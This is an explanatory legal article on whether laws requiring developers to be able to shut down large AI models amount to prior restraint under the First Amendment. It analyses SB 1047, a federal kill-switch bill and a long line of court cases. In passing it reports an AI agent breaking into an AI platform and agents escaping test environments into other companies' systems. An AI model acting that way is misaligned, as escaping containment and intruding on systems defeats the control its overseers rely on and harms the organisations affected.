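# AI model shutdown requirements and the First Amendment rule against prior restraint

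## What a shutdown-capability law requires

A shutdown-capability law requires the developer of a very large AI model to maintain the technical means to shut it down, even if no one ever uses them. This raises the question of whether the requirement violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. One view is that the requirement is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The other is that it regulates the operation of a machine and affects speech only as a side effect.

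No American law in force seems to require that AI models can be shut down, and no court appears to have ruled on whether such a requirement would be a prior restraint. The debate is mostly about two bills: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which has been before Congress since July 2026.

A developer trains a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls and that users reach over the internet, so the developer can end inference by stopping those computers or closing the connection. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that the developer cannot stop.

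### California's SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, passed both houses of the Legislature in the last week of August 2024. It would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing, at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

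Section 22602(k) defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model that the developer controls, and all "covered model derivatives" that the developer controls. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with smaller amounts of fine-tuning, and copies built into other software. A company that ran its model in several data centres and in its own coding tool had to be able to stop every instance. The duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as one on a stranger's computer. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states this explicitly for models with published weights.

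Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting the initial training of a covered model. The duty therefore applied before the model existed or had users, and a developer without this capability could not lawfully begin training. No official had to inspect or approve the capability first, so the bill set a precondition for training but did not require a licence. It left "promptly" undefined and, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out, prescribed no particular method of shutting down. When shutting down a model, a developer had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure such as power or water systems.

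Section 22603(a)(3) of the bill also required each developer to adopt a "safety and security protocol", a written plan for managing the model's dangers. Under subparagraph (H), the plan had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The California Legislature listed no conditions of its own, so a developer could have chosen, for example, the theft of the model's weights or a failed safety test. But the developer had to make sure that the protocol was "implemented as written", so the conditions it chose would have become legally binding once it wrote them down. It also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the state Attorney General the full one on request.

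A separate provision, section 22603(c), went further. It barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms of similar gravity. Because this provision restricted release, a constitutional challenge to it would have differed from a challenge to the shutdown requirement. Arguments about SB 1047 as a whole tend to conflate the two provisions.

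Section 22604(a)(6) placed a parallel duty on companies that rent out computing power. The operator of a large computing cluster had to have written policies and procedures for implementing the capability to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. The duty applied when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. "Large" meant a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. The operator, as well as the developer, would therefore have needed the power to cut off a model, even if the operator had no connection with the developer and did not know what the model produced.

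Section 22606 relied on civil suits by the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those limits were roughly $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer would not have been fined merely for lacking a switch. Cluster operators could be fined without such harm or threat, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages, a declaration that a developer was breaking the law, or an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

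None of this took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He thought a workable framework needed an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, but he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom mentioned neither the shutdown provision nor the First Amendment, so the veto is weak evidence for either side of the constitutional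 argument.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill puts the switch at its centre. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 as H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the print that Lieu's office released, would not impose the duty directly. It would instruct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment and to revisit it every year. The rule would have to make each covered company maintain the technical capability to do four things:

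- stop inference, so that the system produces no more output;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

Suspending selected users differs from using a kill switch because a company would need to be able to cut off an individual whom a federal official had named without interrupting service for everyone else. The risk that justifies a suspension may be a "covered incident", the bill's term for events such as a loss of control over the system, or a violation of law or of the company's own terms of service. The capability section requires only that companies have the means to suspend users. The power to compel their use is in a separate emergency section, which lets the Secretary order action after determining that a covered incident has occurred.

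According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system under a graduated framework. But the bill only lists throttling among milder measures, along with disabling a single capability or reverting to an earlier version, that the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the rule and could leave out. This matters for any argument that the duty is narrowly drawn, because the bill requires the ability to shut a system down fully but lets an agency decide whether to require the milder measures.

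The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at prevailing US cloud prices as the Secretary determines them. The company must operate the system or a product containing it and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. Unlike SB 1047, the bill sets no threshold for the number of computing operations and does not fix the date at which the price of computing applies. If that price falls, an older system could conceivably drop below the $100 million threshold, although the Secretary would update the definitions by rule every year.

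After notice and a hearing, a company that failed to keep the shutdown capability would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The government would not have to show that anyone was harmed. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of finding them.

As of late November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress sits in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then hold the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership.

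### What the state laws in force leave out

Since the veto, three large states have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no shutdown requirement, and Illinois's SB 315 does not appear to contain one either.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) came from Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047. It keeps that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the shutdown requirement with a publication requirement. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects, including security for unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. Shutdown is not one of the ten. But a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million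 per violation, so California can enforce a voluntary promise in the framework to keep a switch or to use one in stated circumstances. The developer can withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, likewise requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks from January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's one precondition for developing, deploying or running a frontier model in New York is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state and have paid its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, the section describes no step at which an official approves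 or refuses it, and the stated penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessment.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Act repeats California's ten framework subjects almost word for word and adds yearly independent audits, both from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, lists the main duties as frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, registration and audits, none of which concerns shutdown. Later that month, with all three state laws enacted, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu stated that developers were not required to maintain a working ability to intervene. The statutes support that statement, although the office was advocating for a bill and had a reason to say that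 the law has a gap.

### Four acts behind the phrase "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" for at least four different legal acts, and the First Amendment treats them differently.

The duty SB 1047 and the federal bill share is to keep the capability to shut a model down. A developer complies by building and maintaining a shutdown mechanism, and the model still answers questions as before. The burden is the engineering cost and the limits on how the developer may arrange its systems.

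SB 1047 included a requirement that companies write down the conditions for a shutdown. The federal bill has no equivalent. Making a company state its plans raises the constitutional problem of compelled speech, which is separate from prior restraint, where the government forbids speech.

A developer's own decision to shut down a model ordinarily raises no constitutional issue, because the First Amendment restrains governments. A company that retires a product or suspends a faulty one imposes no restraint in the legal sense, unless officials have pressured it to act. SB 1047 would have complicated this by requiring developers to carry out their shutdown protocols as written. A company would have written its shutdown condition voluntarily, but once that condition was met, it would have broken the law by keeping the model running.

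*A government order to stop* is the only one of these acts in which the state itself stops a running model. The federal bill would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. SB 1047 gave no agency that power, though a court could presumably have issued an injunction with a similar effect, for instance against a developer that had released a model in breach of the ban on unreasonable risk. The government can also order a shutdown without a kill-switch statute. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive under export law took two Anthropic models offline.

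Much of the disagreement comes from people thinking of different provisions. Someone who calls a kill-switch law censorship usually means the order to shut a model down, while someone who compares it to the brakes on a car means the requirement that a shutdown be possible. Each may be right about the provision they have in mind. The federal bill contains both, and a court could uphold one and strike down the other.

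### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment names only Congress, but the Supreme Court also applies it to the states, so a California statute and a federal one are subject to the same rules.

A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that forbids speech in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. In the leading case, Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a state court's order that barred the publisher of a Minneapolis newspaper from publishing more scandalous or defamatory issues. The publisher could still be sued for libel over past issues. Courts consider prior restraint more serious than later punishment because it keeps the words from reaching anyone, and they require the government to meet a heavy burden to justify it.

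An *incidental burden* is a limit on speech that is a side effect of a rule aimed at something else. For example, when an inspector closes a theatre because its exits violate the fire code, the play stops too.

A rule is *content-neutral* if it applies regardless of the subject or viewpoint of what is said. A limit on loudspeaker volume in a park is content-neutral, while a ban on political speeches over the same loudspeakers is content-based. Whether a rule is content-neutral is separate from whether its burden on speech is incidental, because a rule like the volume limit can regulate speech directly and still be neutral.

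*Strict scrutiny* is the test that courts apply to content-based rules, and few laws pass it. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest, so a law normally fails if a less restrictive alternative would work as well.

The *O'Brien test* is the intermediate standard for rules on conduct that also burden expression. It comes from United States v. O'Brien (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in protest at the Vietnam War. Such a rule stands if it meets four requirements:

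1. The rule lies within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

The last requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the Court later explained that the government need not choose the least restrictive method available. A rule qualifies if the government's interest would be served less effectively without it. The requirement that the interest be unrelated to expression matters more to the outcome. In Texas v. Johnson (1989), the Court found that Texas had prosecuted a flag burner because of the message the act conveyed, so it set the O'Brien test aside and applied a much stricter one.

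## The case that a shutdown duty is a prior restraint

Opponents of a shutdown duty can draw on a line of Supreme Court decisions that began in 1931. In most of them, officials closed or tried to close a newspaper, cinema or bookshop, and defended this as ordinary action against a nuisance or a criminal business. The Court ruled against the officials because the closure kept people from publishing, showing or selling material that the Constitution might protect. Opponents can argue that a deployed model is a similar outlet, and that a law requiring a shutdown switch prepares for its closure. None of these decisions concerned AI, so applying them to a model relies on analogy.

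### Near v. Minnesota

Minnesota passed its Public Nuisance Law in 1925. According to MinnPost (2016), two state legislators drafted it in reaction to personal attacks in the *Rip-saw*, a Duluth newspaper, whose publisher died before anyone could use the law against him. The law let a judge shut down a publication without a jury. Anyone who regularly published a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper was guilty of a nuisance, and the county attorney could sue to stop the paper. If the county attorney and the state Attorney General both declined, any citizen of the county could sue. Truth was a defence only if the publisher also showed that the articles appeared "with good motives and for justifiable ends". Anyone who disobeyed the judge's order faced a fine of up to $1,000 or up to a year in jail.

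Two years later, Jay Near and Howard Guilford started the *Saturday Press* in Minneapolis. Over nine issues, they claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling, bootlegging and racketeering in the city while officials looked away. The articles were crudely antisemitic. They also accused the police chief, Frank Brunskill, of taking part in graft and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of knowing about the rackets and failing to act. Brunskill stopped vendors from selling the paper, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*. Then Olson, as one of the officials it had accused, sued under the 1925 law and asked a judge to close the paper.

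On November 22, 1927, before any trial, the court forbade the two men to circulate the old issues or publish new ones. At the trial, Olson introduced the nine issues as evidence and Near called no witnesses. The judge declared the paper a public nuisance and permanently barred the defendants from publishing any "malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper", under that name or any other. Minnesota's highest court upheld the order, finding that it did not stop Near from running "a newspaper in harmony with the public welfare".

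In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Court had to judge the law by its "operation and effect", whatever the state called it. In practice, officials could bring a publisher before a judge, who would suppress the paper unless the publisher proved that what it printed was true and published with good motives. The judge would then punish any revival of the paper as contempt, or disobedience of a court. Hughes called this "of the essence of censorship".

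Minnesota had argued that the law dealt with the business of publishing defamation rather than with publication. Hughes answered that someone with a right to print one issue also has a right to print the next: "He does not lose his right by exercising it." The state also relied on the defence of truth. Hughes replied that if a legislature could demand proof of truth from Near, it could demand it from any publisher at any time, before an administrative officer or a judge. He wrote that it would then be "but a step to a complete system of censorship".

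The majority allowed exceptions. In wartime, the government may prevent actual obstruction of recruiting, or publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops. It may also act against obscene publications and against incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force. The Court left open how far judges may restrain publication to protect private rights. A government defending the shutdown of a model that gave out instructions for a weapon might compare those instructions to the sailing dates. But each exception concerns a particular kind of content, and a shutdown stops everything the model produces.

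Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought that the Minnesota law was not a previous restraint. He argued that the term historically referred to licensers reading manuscripts before they were printed. Minnesota had no such official, and a court acted only after publication, forbidding only the continuation of what it had already found to be a nuisance. Butler called the comparison with the English licensers "fanciful". He also asked why the state could close a regularly obscene paper, as the majority seemed to concede, but not a regularly defamatory one.

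The majority's answer depends on why it considered stopping a newspaper worse than punishing it. Hughes pointed out that Minnesota's libel laws remained available. In a libel case, a court judges words that readers have already seen. Under the injunction, Near would have had to satisfy a judge about articles he had not yet written, and risk jail if he guessed wrongly. The public would never have read whatever he left out. Hughes thought this especially dangerous when the articles concerned officials' misconduct, because the power to suppress them would protect the people in office.

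The Court later gave more general reasons in Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad (1975), after a city refused to let the musical *Hair* use its theatre. It wrote that "a free society prefers to punish the few who abuse rights of speech" rather than throttle everyone beforehand. The Court reasoned that it is hard to know in advance what someone will say, and that the line between lawful and unlawful speech is often so fine that a censor will make mistakes.

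### Later cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) extended the rule to officials who had no formal power to ban anything. Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent distributors notices listing books it considered objectionable and, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, threatened them with prosecution. No judge supervised the notices before the commission sent them, and the state provided no judicial review afterwards. Distributors could legally ignore the notices, but the Court still treated the scheme as a prior restraint. It also said that any system of prior restraints faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", a phrase courts have repeated ever since.

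Even a claim of national security did not overcome that presumption in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The government wanted to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. In a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had not met its "heavy burden". The Court did not explain what would have met that burden, and all nine justices wrote separately.

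Writers on AI law often take the missing standard from one of those separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wrote in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, attributes these words to the Court's unsigned opinion. The mistake is understandable because the newspapers had only four other votes and could not have won without Stewart and White. But the phrase is not a holding, so a court considering an AI shutdown could treat it as strong guidance but would not be bound by it.

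In United States v. Progressive (1979), a federal judge found the danger great enough to order a magazine not to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher write that the bomb's destructive power was already proven, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. When they wrote in September 2025, they could say that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government would have more evidence today, since AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but it would still have to connect that evidence to the particular model it wanted to stop.

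The nuisance argument returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Vance v. Universal Amusement Co* (1980). A Texas law treated the habitual use of a building for showing obscene films as a public nuisance, alongside gambling, prostitution and bullfighting. A county attorney told the landlord of the King Arts Theatre, an adults-only cinema, that he planned to have the cinema closed to prevent future showings. In October 1973 the landlord gave notice to end the cinema's lease, and the cinema then sued. As the lower courts read the law, a judge who found that a cinema had shown obscene films could forbid it to show films that no court had yet examined.

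Texas argued that such an order restrained speech no more than the criminal law did, since showing obscene films was already a crime. The Court disagreed because a cinema owner who defies a temporary order would presumably be in contempt even if the film later proved lawful, whereas an owner prosecuted for showing a lawful film goes free. The only safe course under such an order is therefore not to show the film until the case is over. It made no difference that a judge rather than a censor gave the order. The Court objected mainly to these procedures, however, and noted that the appeals court, whose judgment it upheld, had not ruled out every prior restraint on communication. The comparison with AI is closest where a developer must keep a model switched off while it disputes the finding that led to the order.

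The state had stronger facts in *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1989). Three adult bookshops and their staff had 39 convictions for selling obscene publications. In March 1984, prosecutors sued under Indiana's racketeering law and asked for the shops and all their contents. A judge heard only the prosecution's evidence, found probable cause and ordered the seizure the same day. The sheriff padlocked the shops, and a few days later officers carried away thousands of books and films. The trial court never scheduled a trial.

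The Supreme Court struck down the seizure, rejecting the view of Indiana's highest court that it had nothing to do with what the books said. The Indiana court had reasoned that the state was taking the assets of a racketeering business, as it might take a bank account, so it didn't matter whether any particular book was obscene. A government defending an AI shutdown would make much the same argument, that it is turning off a dangerous machine and has no interest in the text the machine produces. The Supreme Court accepted that Indiana's law was no pretext, but it found that the seizure was meant to end the sale of obscene material at those shops, and that a state could not avoid the usual safeguards by "merely recategorizing" obscenity as racketeering. Probable cause may justify seizing most property, but not taking books out of circulation before a hearing at which the owner can answer.

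The decision also has two limits that would help the government. The Court left open whether a state could take a bookshop after a trial, though it largely sided with the government on that question four years later in Alexander v. United States. It also did not rule on the seizure of non-expressive property, because the shop had not challenged it. A government could therefore argue that processors and servers, like a bookshop's shelves, are non-expressive property.

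The case nearest to an AI shutdown is *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. WeChat is a Chinese messaging and payment app that then had about 19 million regular users in the United States. In August 2020, President Trump ordered a ban on transactions related to it, citing the risk that the Chinese Communist Party could obtain Americans' data. The Commerce Department's list of banned transactions included distributing WeChat through app stores and providing internet services that kept it running. The Secretary of Commerce said the app would, for practical purposes, "be shut down in the U.S." Michael Bien, a lawyer for the users who sued, told Fortune (2020) that the country had never before shut down a major communications platform, even in wartime.

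The users won a nationwide injunction on September 19, the day before the ban was due to start. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found serious questions about whether the ban was "the equivalent of censorship of speech or a prior restraint". She relied on evidence that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity through a WeChat group of 420 people, many of whom were elderly or spoke little English. Beeler also doubted that the ban would survive the less strict test for content-neutral rules. The government had offered little evidence that cutting off every American user would protect national security, and it could have taken narrower steps, such as keeping the app off government devices.

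The ruling shows that users of a service can bring this kind of claim even if its owner does not, and that a judge may treat closing a whole platform as a restraint even if no official has read any messages. But it is weak precedent. "Serious questions" is a lower standard than a likelihood of winning, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021 before an appeals court had decided the constitutional issue. Someone who loses one AI model can usually switch to another, while Peng's clients had no such substitute. And in TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would end TikTok's American service unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

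### Who has made the argument about AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised prior restraint in 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering an order requiring government testing and approval of AI models before release. In a news article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Thierer said that American technology regulation has mostly responded to harm after it occurs, and suggested that government oversight of releases could violate the First Amendment. He thought a rule meant to make a model "safe" could probably avoid regulating speech along some dimensions, but at some point it might not. An approval requirement resembles the old English licensing of books, because nothing may be released until an official agrees. SB 1047's shutdown provision required no official's agreement, so Thierer's objection does not address it.

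The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a broader claim after a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to block access to two of its models. Cato argued that "AI tools are speech" because the tools reflect their developers' views and choices and give users countless ways to express themselves. It warned that "a decision by one government official can silence entire models" and called for limits on executive powers such as export controls and emergency declarations. Cato's argument against this shutdown would extend easily to the emergency orders in the federal AI Kill Switch Act, but Cato does not discuss a law that only requires a company to be able to shut a model down.

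Mark and Scher favour regulation, and they distinguish two kinds of prior restraint in a way that gives the government more room to regulate. A "classic" prior restraint flatly prohibits publishing something, as the orders in Near and the Pentagon Papers case did. They would include a law classifying AI research in this group, and they expect courts to uphold such a law only on hard evidence of grave and immediate harm. An "administrative" prior restraint is a licensing scheme, under which people may speak once an official has approved. They include in this group requirements for government approval of model releases or of public access to a hosted model.

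Courts will accept a licensing scheme for speech if it has enough safeguards. Mark and Scher list these safeguards as clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Most of the list comes from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The U.S. Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, and required any restraint before a court ruling to be as short as practical. Mark and Scher add that a content-neutral scheme that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need these safeguards.

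They do not apply the distinction to a shutdown duty. An order to stop a running model would seem closer to their classic type, since it forbids all further output and gives the developer no way to apply to resume. A rule that makes a switch a condition of training or operating a model looks more like part of a licensing scheme, and a mild one if no official has to approve the switch. An opponent of the duty could reply that the administrative label helps the government only if the safeguards exist. The presumption in Bantam Books covers "any system of prior restraints", and in Vance the Court tested a judge's injunction against the standards it had set for Maryland's film board.

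### From the cases to a switch

The argument against a shutdown duty has three steps, and the last is the hardest to support. The first is that a model is a means of producing and receiving speech. People use models to draft letters, translate articles and ask about politics or medicine, and developers decide how the models should answer. Whether the output is legally anyone's speech is disputed, but the WeChat case suggests that a challenger may not need to win that dispute entirely. The plaintiffs there wanted to keep using the app to communicate, and the judge did not ask whether the app itself was speaking.

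The next claim is that a shutdown silences all of this speech at once. It goes further than the order in Near, which left the defendants free to print a newspaper that a judge would approve of. A full shutdown under SB 1047 would have stopped the model and every derivative the developer controlled, cutting off cooking advice and legal research along with the dangerous output. It would resemble the seizure in Fort Wayne Books, where officers emptied the shops without first establishing which books were unlawful. The reply is that users keep every other means of speaking, including other models. That reply has some force against an order that stops one model, but less against an order that stops several leading models together.

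Finally, the challenger has to show that requiring the switch is itself a restraint, even before anyone uses it. Suppose a state required every large newspaper to fit its presses with a device that could stop them immediately. Most American lawyers would probably expect a court to strike down that law even if no official had yet asked for the presses to stop, and would not be reassured that the device only made stopping them possible.

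The cases give this intuition some support. In Bantam Books, the Court found a prior restraint even though officials had only threatened distributors and had not banned any books. In Near, Hughes objected to letting legislatures create the "machinery" for deciding which publications were justified. The Court explained in Freedman that a speaker may challenge a licensing law that gives officials too much discretion, even if the speaker never applied for a licence, because the danger lies partly in the existence of the power.

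The federal bill is more exposed to this argument than SB 1047 was, because it pairs the switch with an official's power to order its use. A developer would know who could stop its model and by what means. The bill would also require a company to be able to suspend a risky "pattern of use." If officials defined that pattern by the subjects people asked about, the result would look much like Rhode Island's list of objectionable books. SB 1047 gave no agency the power to order a shutdown, so a challenger would have had to rely on the possibility that a court or a later law would supply it.

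A challenge to either bill is difficult because a capability requirement doesn't forbid anyone to say anything. By contrast, Rhode Island's commission had sent its notices, and Maryland's law kept films off the screen until the board approved them. In Alexander, the Court described prior restraints as orders "forbidding certain communications" in advance, which a duty to install a switch does not do. A developer could answer that it would make its model's answers more cautious to avoid provoking the official who could turn it off. But in the part of Fort Wayne Books that upheld Indiana's use of its racketeering law against obscenity, the Court accepted that some booksellers might remove lawful books from their shelves out of caution, and held that the mere assertion of possible self-censorship was not enough to make the law unconstitutional.

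## The case that a shutdown duty only burdens conduct

A government defending a shutdown duty would rely on two Supreme Court decisions about adult bookshops. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a prosecutor wanted to close a shop for a year because customers were having sex there. *Alexander v. United States* (1993) concerned the confiscation of an entire chain after a jury convicted its owner of racketeering. Each order kept customers from getting lawful books and films there, but the Court found no prior restraint in either case. The government could argue that a duty to keep a shutdown switch is milder than either order because it doesn't close a business or confiscate property. Neither case involved software, so this side of the debate also depends on analogy.

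### Arcara v. Cloud Books

Cloud Books ran the Village Book and News Store in Kenmore, New York. The store sold sexually explicit books and magazines and showed explicit films. An undercover deputy sheriff reported seeing sexual acts and solicitation of prostitution there on several occasions. Richard Arcara, the Erie County district attorney, then sued under the state's Public Health Law. That law treated any place used for "lewdness, assignation, or prostitution" as a nuisance and required a court to close it for a year.

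In a later ruling in the same case, *People ex rel. Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals said that nobody claimed the shop's owner had committed a crime. The owner knew what customers were doing and did nothing to stop it. The district attorney had not prosecuted any customers or asked for an injunction against the sexual acts themselves.

From the start, as Arcara's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument, the shop argued that closure would be an impermissible prior restraint. Two lower New York courts rejected that argument, but in 1985 the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, sided with the shop. It held that closure would burden bookselling and that the district attorney had not shown it to be the least restrictive way to end the nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed in July 1986 by six votes to three.

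Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion set out the O'Brien test and explained why it did not apply, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc. (1986)*. The draft-card burning in O'Brien was a protest, but the sexual activity in the bookstore "manifests absolutely no element of protected expression", and selling books in the same building could not protect it. Burger also feared that the store's argument had no limit, because almost any penalty burdens speech somehow. A newspaper fined for dumping waste, for instance, has less money for reporters.

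The Court therefore confined First Amendment review of such side effects to two situations. In the first, "conduct with a significant expressive element" led to the penalty, as in O'Brien. In the second, a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Burger's example was Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), about a tax on large quantities of ink and paper that in practice only newspapers paid. A health law that could close a hotel or a bar as easily as a bookshop fitted neither description, so the shop received no First Amendment review, not even under the O'Brien test.

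In a footnote on prior restraint, the Court wrote that the owners were "free to carry on their bookselling business at another location", even if one was hard to find. It added that nobody had decided in advance that any particular material was forbidden, and that the closure had "nothing to do with any expressive conduct at all".

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority but added a warning in a concurrence that Justice John Paul Stevens joined. She compared the case to arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation, which nobody would analyse as a restriction on news. But she would have reviewed the closure more closely if the state had used the nuisance law as "a pretext for closing down a bookstore because it sold indecent books". Nothing in the case suggested that it had. The three dissenters wanted closer review even without a pretext, so five of the nine justices would have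 applied it to a pretextual closure. An AI developer could use this warning if an official cited safety to stop a model whose political answers the official disliked, but it would be harder to use against a duty that applies to every developer above a certain size.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting with Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, argued that the First Amendment forbids laws that abridge speech, whether or not they are directed at speech. He thought that shutting a bookshop impairs speech directly and substantially, so the state should at least have to show that no less drastic measure would work.

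Legal scholars have also doubted that Burger's two situations are the only ones that trigger First Amendment scrutiny. A year before Arcara, in United States v. Albertini, the Court applied the O'Brien test to a man who joined a protest on a military base after officials had barred him from it. His offence was entering the base, which is arguably no more expressive than the prostitution in Arcara. Michael Dorf, a law professor, concluded that in practice the Court reviews substantial side effects on speech and ignores most others. Elena Kagan, before she joined the Court, suspected that the justices were reacting to a sense that the government had an improper motive.

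If Dorf's reading is right, a duty to keep a shutdown switch could avoid First Amendment review because it barely burdens speech, while an order cutting millions of people off from a model might not. Under Kagan's reading, the size of the burden matters less than the reason for imposing it.

### New York's second ruling and California's speech clause

The case returned to New York, where the shop won again in December 1986. This time the New York Court of Appeals relied on the state constitution, which can protect speech more strongly than the First Amendment does. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler wrote for a unanimous court that the test is "not who is aimed at but who is hit". Closing a bookshop for a year restricts bookselling, so the state had to prove that closure was no broader than necessary. It could do so by showing that arrests or an injunction had failed. The district attorney had tried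 neither, and the court dismissed the request for closure.

Wachtler also noticed a contradiction in the case made by Arcara, the district attorney. Arcara had argued that closing the shop would effectively stop the sexual acts while doing little harm to bookselling, because the shop could move next door. But the customers could follow the shop and continue the acts there. A government that shuts down an AI model would face a similar difficulty. It would want to argue that users lose little because they can switch to a rival model, but a person planning a cyberattack can switch too. The government would need evidence that the danger is specific to the model it wants to stop, for example because that model has escaped its developer's control.

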